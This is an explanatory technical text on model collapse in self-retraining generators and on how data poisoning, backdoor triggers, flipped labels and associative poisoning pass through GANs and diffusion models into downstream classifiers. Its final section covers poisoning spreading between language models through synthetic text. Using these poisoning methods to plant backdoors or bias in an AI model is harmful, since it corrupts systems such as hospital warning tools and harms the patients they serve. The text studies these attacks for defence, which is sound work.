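Collapse can occur without a neural network, for example when a Gaussian (the bell curve) is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. The first curve has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each round draws 100 samples from the current curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. The next round discards those samples and starts from the new curve.

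The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean. That mean lies in the middle of whatever samples happened to come up, so it is slightly closer to them than the true mean is, and the variance comes out slightly too small. With $n$ samples,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_{t+1}] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2_t]$$

For $n = 100$, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds about 37% is left, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

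The mean drifts too. Each round moves it by a random amount whose variance is a hundredth of the curve's current variance, and nothing pulls it back. The expected squared drift grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. After 100 rounds, the expected squared drift is 0.63 of the original variance, so the centre of the curve is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that this equality also holds in loops that keep their old data.

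The textbook correction, dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, removes the downward bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but it doesn't stop the collapse. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. Both results hold because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the variance, so it usually shrinks over many rounds, while a few runs in which it grows enormously keep the average at 1. After 100 rounds, a typical run retains about 36% of the variance with the correction and about 13% without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging collapse by single runs, because training a large model many times to average the results is too expensive.

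Larger samples slow the drift. With 10,000 samples per round, the loop takes about 10,000 rounds to lose as much variance as the loop with the smaller sample lost in 100.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Shrinking variance removes a larger share of extreme samples than of mildly unusual ones. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the centre doesn't move, the share of samples more than one original standard deviation from the centre falls from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

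Categories have a similar problem. If 1% of the hospital's patients have a rare condition, a sample of 100 patients includes none of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, which is 37% again. A condition that affects 10% of patients is missing from only about one sample in 38,000. The loss is permanent under this procedure, because a generator trained on a sample without the condition can't learn to generate it, and neither can any generator trained on its output.

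GANs face a further risk because mode collapse can remove a rare condition even when the training files include it. In each round, the condition can therefore be lost either because the files omit it or because the GAN fails to reproduce it. The loss may affect groups of people as well as diseases. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of rare modes as the erasure of culturally, linguistically or demographically under-represented content.

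### Replacement, accumulation and fresh data

The Gaussian loop discards everything except its latest output. Real retraining may keep more, and most of the disagreement about model collapse comes down to how much. Researchers study three main arrangements:

- Replacement. Each new generator trains only on the output of earlier ones.
- Accumulation. The original real data stay in the training set, and each round's synthetic data join them. In a variant, only the latest synthetic data join the real data, and older batches are dropped.
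- Fresh data. Each round brings new real records as well as synthetic ones.

The hospital could be in any of these regimes. If privacy rules make it delete its patient records after training the first generator, it is in the replacement regime from then on. If it keeps the records, it can accumulate data, and if it adds new patients' records every year, it has fresh data.

### StyleGAN2 trained on its own faces

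The best-known experiment on GANs is in "Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD", which Alemohammad and colleagues first posted in July 2023. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels, then trained each new StyleGAN2 from scratch on 70,000 images generated by the previous one. Besides FID, they measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and diversity by recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones.

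With ordinary sampling, FID rose over the generations while precision and recall steadily fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger with each generation and was obvious by the ninth. Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the general decline to the finite size of each training set, as in the Gaussian case. That probably isn't the main cause here, because a Gaussian refitted to 70,000 samples would barely change in nine rounds. A GAN's sampling error is larger, since it has far more to estimate than a mean and a variance, but the cross-hatching looks more like a flaw in the network that every generation repeats. The researchers suggest that it may be a fingerprint of StyleGAN2's design.

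They then sampled for quality over diversity by setting truncation to 0.7, where 1 means no truncation. This raised precision but made recall fall faster than before, and FID still rose. A developer who inspected individual faces would have seen good images throughout, even though the faces were growing more alike. Similarly, when a diffusion model was trained on handwritten digits without a bias towards quality, its digits were illegible by the tenth generation, while with a mild bias they stayed legible but converged towards a single way of writing each digit.

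This matters because almost everybody samples for quality in some way, if only by keeping the best-looking images. Outsiders who rate the images could also use this to steer the retraining.

Another StyleGAN2 loop kept all 70,000 real photographs and added every earlier generation's output. The decline was slower, but FID still doubled by the fifth round before levelling off. By the sixth generation, the training set held 350,000 synthetic faces alongside the real ones. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the damage. In a separate test that replaced earlier data instead of adding to it, they trained a simpler design, a Wasserstein GAN, on its own handwritten digits for 100 generations, and both quality and diversity fell throughout.

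Adding new real samples each round gave better results, though the tests covered only Gaussians and a diffusion model. The error settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. In the Gaussian tests, modest amounts of synthetic data reduced the error, since synthetic samples carry some information from real records used in earlier rounds. Beyond a certain amount, synthetic data increased the error, and sampling for quality lowered that threshold.

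### A condition for stability

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, came to a more hopeful conclusion about fixed real data. They consider a generator that retrains each round on the same real records plus $s$ synthetic records for every real one, all drawn from its latest version. They compare it with the best model that its design allows, meaning the one it would reach with unlimited real data. A generator that starts close enough to this best model gets closer to it with each round if

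$$s\left(1 + \frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the best model's output and the real data, so a more capable design has a smaller $\varepsilon$. The constant $\alpha$ describes how sharply the likelihood peaks at the best model, and $L$ describes how much that sharpness can vary between data points. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the condition becomes $s < 1/2$, or fewer than one synthetic record for every two real ones.

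The condition is sufficient for stability, and Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. A Gaussian suggests that it is stricter than it needs to be. With unlimited samples, the new mean is a weighted average of the true mean $\mu$ and the old estimate, so

$$\mu_{t+1} - \mu = \frac{s}{1+s}\,(\mu_t - \mu)$$

Even with four synthetic records for each real one, a fifth of the existing error disappears every round. With limited samples, each round also adds a little new error, so some always remains. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a stable loop then stays near the best model instead of reaching it.

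The experiments used diffusion models and flow models, all of which diverged when trained only on their own output. With the real data kept in the training set, the diffusion model EDM was stable on CIFAR-10 at every ratio tested, up to one synthetic image per real one. On faces it was stable only when $s$ was below about 0.5. Each round continued training the existing generator instead of starting a new one, which may have made stability easier to achieve.

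These results don't contradict the StyleGAN2 experiment, in which $s$ was already 1 in the second generation and 5 in the sixth. The theorem assumes training by maximum likelihood, so it doesn't cover GANs anyway, and Bertrand and colleagues didn't test any.

A cruder argument does cover GANs. Let $d_t$ be the total variation distance between real data and the output of generator $t$, and let $\lambda$ again be the synthetic share of the training data. The training mixture is then at distance $\lambda d_t$ from the real data. If training the next generator adds an error of at most $e$, then

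$$d_{t+1} \le \lambda d_t + e$$

and the distance can never exceed $e/(1-\lambda)$. With $e = 0.05$, this limit is 0.1 if half the data are synthetic and 0.5 if 90% are. If all of them are synthetic, the errors can keep adding up until the distance reaches its maximum of 1. The number $e$ has to cover every fault in a round and, as with the single-round bound, a faint texture on every image is enough to make it 1 and the bound useless.

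### Replacing or accumulating

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation directly. Their theory uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each round, the current model produces new labels with random noise, and the next model learns from them. Let $c$ be the expected error of the first model, which trains on real data. After $n$ rounds of fitting, the expected errors are

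$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c$$

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however long the loop runs. This is because the data from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the pool when they are added, so their noise shifts the model by $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error.

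The proof relies on the noise in different rounds being independent. The final model's deviation from the truth is proportional to $E_1 + E_2/2 + E_3/3 + \dots$, where $E_i$ is the noise in round $i$. Independent noise partly cancels out, so only the squares of these terms add up. If the error were the same in every round, nothing would cancel and the total would be $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ times that error. This multiplier is 2.9 after ten rounds and 5.2 after 100, and it grows without limit, though very slowly. StyleGAN2's cross-hatching looks like an error of this kind, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

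The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on short children's stories, and the models' error rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Having more data could explain part of this difference, so they also tried replacement with an all-synthetic training set that grew each round. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Under accumulation, the performance of a diffusion model that generates molecular structures stayed steady for eight rounds.

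The exception was a set of variational autoencoders (autoencoders that can also generate new images) trained on faces. Accumulation slowed their decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues didn't test a GAN, but this experiment is the most similar to training one on images, and it had the least reassuring result.

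For the Gaussian, keeping the original data prevents nearly all of the loss of variance. Turgeman and Tirer prove that if a loop starts with 100 real samples and keeps all data from every round, its expected variance stays at 98% or more of the true value, even if all later data are synthetic. When each round's data replaced the previous round's, 37% was left after 100 rounds. The loop that keeps all data still never improves on its first estimate, because synthetic data add no new information.

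An alternative is to discard the real data and generate more samples in each round. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) reports that controlling the error in an all-synthetic loop requires the sample size to grow with the fourth power of the number of rounds, so the tenth round would need 10,000 times as many samples as the first. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) proposes correcting bad samples between rounds.

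### Generative replay over many rounds

Generative replay, the method of Shin and colleagues, is a replacement loop for each old task. Real data arrive with every new task, but they contain nothing about the old tasks, whose real records are gone. When the tenth task arrives, the generated examples of the first task come from the ninth generator in a row, and only the first of those nine was trained on real examples of that task.

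In *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025) trained StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model on Flowers102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, then repeatedly retrained each model on its own output. In each round, they also trained a classifier on the generated images and tested it on real photographs.

FID rose until the generated flowers were about as far from the real ones as CIFAR-10 is, and CIFAR-10 contains no flowers. The classifier failed much sooner, with accuracy falling within a few rounds to near random guessing, which is about 1% for 102 classes. The labels were drifting faster than the images, so a generator given the label "daffodil" could produce a plausible flower that wasn't a daffodil. Another measure of distance between datasets stayed stable for StyleGAN2 throughout, so a developer who relied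 on it alone would have missed the failure.

The result doesn't carry over exactly to Shin and colleagues' system, in which the old solver labels the generated examples. If the solver correctly classifies the flower as a tulip, it can correct the generator's label, but it can't bring back daffodils that the generator no longer produces.

Zverev and colleagues also examined two existing replay systems. They trained classifiers on flower images generated by GAN Memory, which uses a GAN, and found that the classifiers represented real flowers very differently from generated ones. For DDGR, which uses a diffusion model, a simple linear test on the classifier's internal representation separated real images from generated ones with at least 99.9% accuracy. These results show that real and generated images differ, but not that the difference does harm.

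They conclude that collapse is inevitable in generative replay. The fall in accuracy is strong evidence against relying on a long chain of generators with no real data, but weaker evidence about a short chain or a system that keeps even a few real examples from each old task, because they tested neither.

### Is collapse likely?

By 2024, newspapers and scientific journals were warning that training AI models on their own output would ruin them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this fear rests largely on experiments that delete all earlier data after each round. Developers of large language models instead keep their old data, collect more, and try to improve its quality. Under those conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues say, the most dramatic kinds of collapse are easy to avoid. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study.

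A review of 28 papers found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Under one, collapse is any increase in error compared with training on real data alone. Under another, the error must grow without limit. Others concern shrinking variance, the loss of rare cases, or the appearance of examples that could never occur in the real data.

Whether the StyleGAN2 loop that kept its real photographs collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues called it collapse because FID had doubled. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because FID had then levelled off. Both descriptions of the graph are correct, but the doubling matters more to somebody deciding whether to retrain a GAN, because the first generator was better than all the later ones. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*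 (2024) distinguishes a loop that levels off at a quality below the first generation's from one that doesn't deteriorate at all.

Some theorists think that even realistic mixtures are dangerous. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that adding small, fixed proportions of real data doesn't prevent collapse, and that preventing it takes more human data than earlier work implied. The strong-collapse result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that stops improving can still be useful. But the result matters to anyone who expects more synthetic data to keep helping.

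Researchers disagree much less about replacement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that models are rarely trained this way. They are probably right about large language models, but people often use GANs because the real data are unavailable, as can be the case with hospital records. An outside researcher who receives only a synthetic table, trains a new generator on it and passes on the output has carried out a round of replacement. So has a replay system that has deleted the data from its old tasks.

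The reassuring results come from Gaussians, linear regression, language models, diffusion models and flow models rather than GANs. StyleGAN2 deteriorated on faces and flowers, the Wasserstein GAN deteriorated on digits, and the one StyleGAN2 loop that accumulated data ended with twice its original FID. These GANs are old, and a newer one such as R3GAN, which covers more of its training data, might deteriorate more slowly.

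### How much real data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) give the most exact answer so far, for Gaussians. Their loop resembles data collection from the web: every round adds a batch that mixes new real samples with samples from the latest model, and the training procedure can't tell them apart. All old data stay in the pool. If $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share of batch $t$, $n_t$ its size and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the pool after adding it, then the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

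$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (1-\lambda_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty$$

Each term is the newly added real data as a share of the whole pool. Any constant share of real data in each new batch satisfies the condition if it is above zero, even 1%. That share can also fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly enough. With batches of equal size, $1/\ln(t+2)$ falls slowly enough, but $1/\sqrt{t}$ falls too fast.

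However, convergence can be impractically slow. If synthetic data make up less than half of each batch, halving the squared error of the mean takes about twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. It takes four times as much at a synthetic share of 75%, 32 times as much at 90%, and about $10^{15}$ times as much at 99%. In simulations that began with 20 real samples and added ten per round, the error first rose by 25% at a synthetic share of 90% and by 62% at 99% before falling.

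This result largely reconciles the theorists' conclusions. A small, fixed share of real data is enough if the loop runs forever, but useless if it runs for ten rounds. In practice, the result supports keeping synthetic data below half of each new batch. That threshold comes from work on Gaussians, though, and a generator with systematic flaws might need more real data.

Turgeman and Tirer tested the same setup with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, but didn't test a GAN. At every synthetic share below 100%, FID stayed better than its starting value, although at high shares it eventually stopped improving. When all the added images were synthetic, FID never improved, but it didn't grow without limit.

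Keeping real data is the best-supported defence against model collapse, and it costs little where the law permits it. But old records keep the generator close to past patients, which is a problem when there is concept drift. Adding new real records helps with both collapse and drift, though each new batch gives an attacker another opportunity. Tampering with the retained records would affect every generator trained on them.

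Rare cases need separate attention even when the average looks good, and Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the threat to them is real. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* that rare cases can disappear even when the number of pictures labelled as rare doesn't fall. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing and accessories, with bags as the rare class. Each new generator trained on a mixture of fresh real pictures and the last generator's output, some of it with added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The noise had pushed other items just over the classifier's boundary into "bag" and made the actual bags look less typical.

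In the hospital example, the number of generated patients with the rare condition would stay steady, but they would look less and less like real ones. Counting labels wouldn't reveal this, so the hospital would have to compare the generated patients with real cases of the condition.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the risk before running the loop. They train many generators for one round each, on datasets with different numbers of rare examples, and measure how often each generator produces typical rare examples. They use these measurements to calculate the chance that coverage of typical rare examples will fall below half its proper level after six rounds. For nine of ten generators of two-dimensional points, the forecast was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a kind of diffusion model whose behaviour changed from round to round, it was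 off by 16.4 points. The image experiments used flow models, so it is unknown how well the method would work for image GANs.

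## What passes from poisoned source data through the generator

A generator that fails to reproduce rare patients may also fail to reproduce planted ones. Suppose an attacker can add or alter records in the hospital's files before the generator trains on them, but can't change the generator, its samples or the warning system. If the warning system trains only on synthetic patients, it never receives the attacker's records directly, so the attack works only if the generator reproduces what the attacker planted.

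### A faithful generator

A generator that perfectly reproduces the distribution of its training data also reproduces the share of poisoned records. If 100 of 10,000 training records are poisoned, or 1%, then about 500 of the 50,000 samples the hospital draws will be poisoned too. These 500 are new variations on the planted records, so searching the synthetic data for exact copies of the original 100 wouldn't find them.

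The number of poisoned records may matter as well as their share of the training set. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) cites evidence that about 250 poisoned documents can change a language model's behaviour, whatever the size of the model or its training set. If the same is true of classifiers, a generator trained on too few poisoned records to change a classifier's behaviour could produce enough poisoned samples to change it. But all 500 samples derive from the same 100 records, so they would probably help the attacker less than 500 records made independently.

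In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) found that diffusion models reproduced poisoned training data nearly faithfully. They altered MNIST digits slightly so that a classifier misread them, but kept the correct labels. They then trained six diffusion models, with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training digits altered, and generated 100 images of each digit from each model. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the altered share. It misread 93.6% of the images from the model trained only on altered digits, compared with 0.5% from one trained on the ordinary dataset.

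The classifier also misread the generated digits in much the same way as the altered originals. If it tended to classify altered 3s as 8s, it tended to do the same with generated 3s, although the training labels contained no information about these mistakes. A diffusion model can therefore pass on very small changes to its training images. Beerens and colleagues didn't retrain a classifier on the generated digits, so their result covers only the step from source data to generated images.

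The clearest evidence that GANs faithfully copy flaws in their training data comes from wrong labels. If a tenth of the images labelled "3" are really 7s, the generator matches its training data best by drawing a 7 for a tenth of the requests for a 3. *Latent Space Conditioning on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) found this pattern on MNIST, where an ordinary conditional GAN's accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of wrong labels rose. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues, 2018) reports that wrong labels also make the images themselves worse.

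Thekumparampil and colleagues propose a remedy for random label errors that occur at known rates. Before the discriminator receives a generated image, the training program randomly corrupts the image's label, with the same error rates as in the real data. The generator can then match the real data only by producing images that fit the requested labels. They also consider unknown error rates. An attacker is harder to handle than either case, because the attacker can choose which labels to change instead of changing them at random.

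### Rare classes can concentrate the poison

With a conditional GAN, the amount of poison in the output also depends on which classes the developer requests. Let $w(y)$ be the share of requests that are for class $y$, and $s(y)$ the poisoned share of that class in the training files. The poisoned share of a faithful generator's output is

$$\sum_y w(y)\,s(y)$$

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 records include 100 genuine cases of a rare condition, and the attacker plants 100 false cases with the same label. The false cases are 1% of the records but half of the rare class. The hospital wants a balanced dataset, so it requests the rare condition for 25,000 of its 50,000 generated samples. About 12,500 of those are poisoned, so the poisoned share rises from 1% of the source records to 25% of the generated dataset.

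Balancing the classes by copying real records would concentrate the poison just as much, so this risk is not specific to GANs. But filling rare classes is one of the main reasons to use a GAN, and those are the classes where an attacker needs the fewest poisoned records.

### When the generator drops the poison

Mode collapse could remove the poison by accident, because GANs tend to lose rare kinds of examples and records with a trigger are rare. If the poison is 1% of the data and the generator omits it while reproducing everything else in proportion, the output differs from the training data by a total variation distance of only 0.01, so the developer would probably not notice the omission.

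In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) tested whether a GAN reproduces triggers, although their main aim was to remove a backdoor from a classifier. Defenders usually do this by training the classifier further on clean examples, but they may not have any. Chen and colleagues used GAN-made images instead, so they needed to know whether those images could contain the trigger. Further training on images that did could strengthen the backdoor.

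Researchers worked with a backdoored classifier of German traffic signs. For each class of sign, they searched the GAN's random inputs for images that the classifier assigned to that class and the discriminator rated as realistic. A separate detector, which made no mistakes on its test set, then checked the images for triggers. It found none when the GAN had been trained on clean data.

Chen and colleagues then poisoned the GAN's training data with one kind of nearly invisible trigger. When they poisoned 1% or 2% of the data, the detector still found no triggers. When they poisoned half, it found triggers in 2% of the generated images, whereas a faithful generator would have produced them in about half. The researchers conclude that poison in a GAN's training data would rarely take effect at realistic levels, and they cite earlier evidence that GANs omit complex or under-represented objects.

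The search may explain part of this result. If the GAN's training data contained the classifier's own trigger, a search for any class except the attacker's target would have steered away from triggered images. The German collection has 43 classes, so the target class would account for about 2.3% of the images, close to the 2% that the detector flagged. This may be a coincidence, but the experiment doesn't show whether the GAN lost the trigger or the search avoided it. The difference matters because a developer who retrains a model normally draws samples at random. Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that a GAN can't produce triggered images, but it covers only GANs trained on clean data.

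Some planted patterns survive. *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020) describes hiding a learned pattern in training images so that people can identify images made by a model trained on them. The pattern reappeared consistently in the generated images. Patterns hidden by conventional methods did not, and reading them from the output was no more accurate than guessing. Survival therefore depends on the kind of pattern as well as its frequency. But the learned pattern was probably common in the training data, since it appeared throughout the output, so this is weak evidence about a trigger in 1% of the records.

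### From a poisoned diffusion model to a classifier

The most direct test of the route from poisoned data through a generator to a classifier used diffusion models. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) added a trigger to pictures from several classes and relabelled them as one target class, such as "garbage truck". They trained Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on the resulting data. They then trained one classifier on the poisoned originals and another on the same number of generated images.

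The diffusion model reproduced the trigger more often than it appeared in the training data. If the ten classes were equal in size, poisoning 10% of the dataset put the trigger in about half of the training pictures labelled "garbage truck". The trigger appeared in 73.4% of the pictures generated for that label. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. Mode collapse would have the opposite effect, but this result is a reason not to assume that a generator will dilute poison.

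At a low poisoning level of 1%, most of the generated pictures with a trigger showed an actual garbage truck, even though no picture of a garbage truck in the training data had the trigger. The diffusion model had learned to associate the trigger with the label, but it had replaced the mislabeled object with one that matched the label.

This often weakened the attack on the second classifier. The table gives the attack success rate for two datasets, ImageNette (ten classes) and Caltech15 (fifteen).

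| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned share | Trained on poisoned originals | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, first added pattern | 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
| ImageNette, first added pattern | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, slight warping | 1% | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| ImageNette, slight warping | 5% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, second added pattern | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, second added pattern | 5% | 95.9% | 64.8% |

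The success rate fell in every row, but in some it remained high enough for a useful attack. Correcting the object in the picture doesn't remove the link between the trigger and the label. If the trigger appears only in training pictures labelled "garbage truck", a classifier can still learn to predict that label from the trigger. Clean-label backdoors rely on the same link, and *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes one that passes through a diffusion model to a downstream classifier.

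Training on generated images also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, from 99.4% to 96.9% for ImageNette with the first pattern at 1%, and from 99.8% to 91.0% for Caltech15 with the second. Pan and colleagues present the fall in attack success as a possible defence, but it would be unreliable because the developer doesn't know which trigger the attacker used or how much of the data is poisoned. They also found that putting the trigger on duplicated training images produced more pictures of the wrong object, so an attacker could use duplicates to counter the defence.

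A GAN might behave differently from Stable Diffusion. Truncation might remove more of the poison, but it would also tend to remove the hospital's rare patients.

### Flipped labels in tables

An attacker who wants to do general damage doesn't need a trigger. *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on synthetic tables that stand in for private ones. The attacker could be the owner of the real table, a company hired to generate the synthetic version, or someone who has broken into either one's systems. The damage is hard to detect because an outside user can't compare the synthetic table with the real one.

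Liu and colleagues used three public tables of about 21,000 to 50,000 rows, on incomes, law students and bank loans. In one attack, they flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the yes-or-no labels in the real training data. They then trained three generators on the poisoned data: CTGAN, TVAE (a variational autoencoder for tables) and a flow model. They trained three kinds of classifier on the synthetic tables and tested them on real data. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy compared with clean training data, averaged over all the generators and tables.

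| Labels flipped | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.32% | −4.69% | −2.87% |
| 30% | −2.05% | −9.38% | −4.34% |
| 50% | −43.18% | −41.04% | −44.03% |

The jump between 30% and 50% has a simple explanation. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the correct label for a record with features $x$ is "yes". After somebody flips a random share $r$ of the labels, the probability becomes $\eta_r(x)$, where

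$$\eta_r(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2r)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Flipping 10% of the labels leaves 80% of the original signal, and flipping 30% leaves 40%. In both cases, any record that was more likely than not to be a "yes" still is, so the best possible classifier gives the same answers as before, but it is harder to learn. Flipping half the labels leaves no signal, because every record is then equally likely to be a "yes" or a "no", and no generator or classifier could recover the truth. If a classifier was right 85% of the time before the attack, a relative fall of 44% takes its accuracy to about 48%, roughly that of a coin toss.

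We can therefore learn little about generators from the 50% result. The other two rows show that random flips pass through the generator but do limited harm. Flipping a tenth of the labels reduced accuracy by 1% to 5%, so Liu and colleagues overstate the effect when they say that even small changes can substantially reduce accuracy. An attacker who flipped labels only for one group of patients could do much more harm to that group with the same number of flips, because more than half of its labels could be wrong.

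The results of a second attack are a reason for caution about the smaller differences. This attack removed columns from the real table, keeping only the most predictive 10%, 30% or 50%. Keeping half the columns did the most damage, although it should have done the least. The neural network lost 23.04%, compared with 8.89% when only a tenth of the columns remained. A single table or generator may be distorting the averages, which also do not show how CTGAN, the only GAN of the three generators, performed on its own. The experiment did not train classifiers directly on the flipped real data, so it is unknown whether the generators weakened the flipping attack or made it worse.

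A small loss of accuracy wouldn't prove that an attack had occurred, either. When Liu and colleagues trained the generators for 10 passes through the data instead of 100, the neural network's accuracy fell by 1.61%, not much less than when 10% of the labels were flipped. Distances between the real and synthetic tables were also an unreliable guide. One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, rose by 388% when 10% of the labels were flipped but by only 295% when half were, although the second attack was far more harmful.

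### Changing how two features go together

A more careful attacker can leave the frequency of every feature unchanged. Mohus and colleagues call their method associative poisoning, because it alters only how often two features occur together. Take two yes-or-no features and let $P_{ij}$ be the share of records in which the first has value $i$ and the second has value $j$. The attack changes the four shares to

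$$P_{00} + \varepsilon, \qquad P_{01} - \varepsilon, \qquad P_{10} - \varepsilon, \qquad P_{11} + \varepsilon$$

Adding the shares for either value of either feature gives the same total as before, since every $+\varepsilon$ is paired with a $-\varepsilon$.

Suppose the hospital has 5,000 male and 5,000 female patients, and half of each group has a certain illness. The attacker replaces 500 healthy men with ill men and 500 ill women with healthy women. There are still 5,000 men and 5,000 ill patients, but 60% of the men are now ill, compared with 40% of the women.

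Let $p$ be the total share of records with the first feature and $q$ the total share with the second. The correlation between the two features is

$$\frac{P_{11} - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

Before the attack, all four groups have a share of 0.25, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.5, and the correlation is 0. Afterwards the shares are 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, but $p$ and $q$ are still 0.5, so the correlation is

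$$\frac{0.30 - 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.25} = 0.2$$

Each planted record looks like an ordinary patient's. The tampering shows up in the pattern across the table, so checking records one at a time or counting each feature separately won't reveal it, though checking pairs of features might.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on a version of StyleGAN and a diffusion model. They used photographs of faces and food, and trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each test. There were too many generated images to label by hand, so they used classifiers to detect the features.

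| Pair of features | Generator | Correlation, clean | Correlation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth and lipstick | GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones and male | GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Open mouth and lipstick | Diffusion | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones and male | Diffusion | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil and eggs | GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla and baking soda | GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

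Both kinds of generator reproduced the planted correlation, the GAN more strongly. The frequency of each separate feature didn't change significantly. Image quality was close to that of the clean generators, although the GAN's FID was worse by a small but statistically significant amount on both pairs of facial features. A developer would need clean generators for comparison to notice the difference.

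These were large attacks. At full strength, the one on cheekbones and sex replaced 70,170 of the 121,599 training images, or 58%. By the formula above, this raised the correlation in the training data from −0.25 to about 0.94, but the correlation in the GAN's output reached only 0.44. The GAN trained on clean data weakened the genuine correlation by a similar proportion, from −0.25 to −0.135. So the GAN seems to reproduce associations at roughly half strength whether they are true or planted, though some of that apparent loss comes from mistakes by the classifiers that labelled the images.

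Mohus and colleagues also varied the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. The GAN's correlations rose steadily with that share, and the difference from clean data became statistically significant above 10%. The hospital example, which replaces 10% of the records, is therefore near the limit of what their experiment could detect. Attacks on measured quantities were less reliable. Only one of six attacks on the GAN had a statistically significant effect on the correlations between the average amounts of red, green and blue in each image.

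The experiment didn't include training a downstream model on the generator's output. The likely harm is that a warning system trained on the poisoned synthetic patients could learn to treat being a woman as evidence against the illness, and miss more cases among women. If the attacker altered only the files used to train the generator, tests on unaltered records from real patients could reveal the missed cases, especially if the hospital measured accuracy for men and women separately.

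### Why language models pass on less ordinary poison

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, studied how poisoned data spreads from one language model to another through synthetic text. They poisoned 2% of the first model's training data, gave the model ordinary queries, and counted how many answers contained the planted material. They reported a share below 0.1%, though their detailed results include several higher figures, up to 1.10%, all below the 2% in the training data. The attacks mostly worked well when queries to the first model were about the planted topic or included the trigger.

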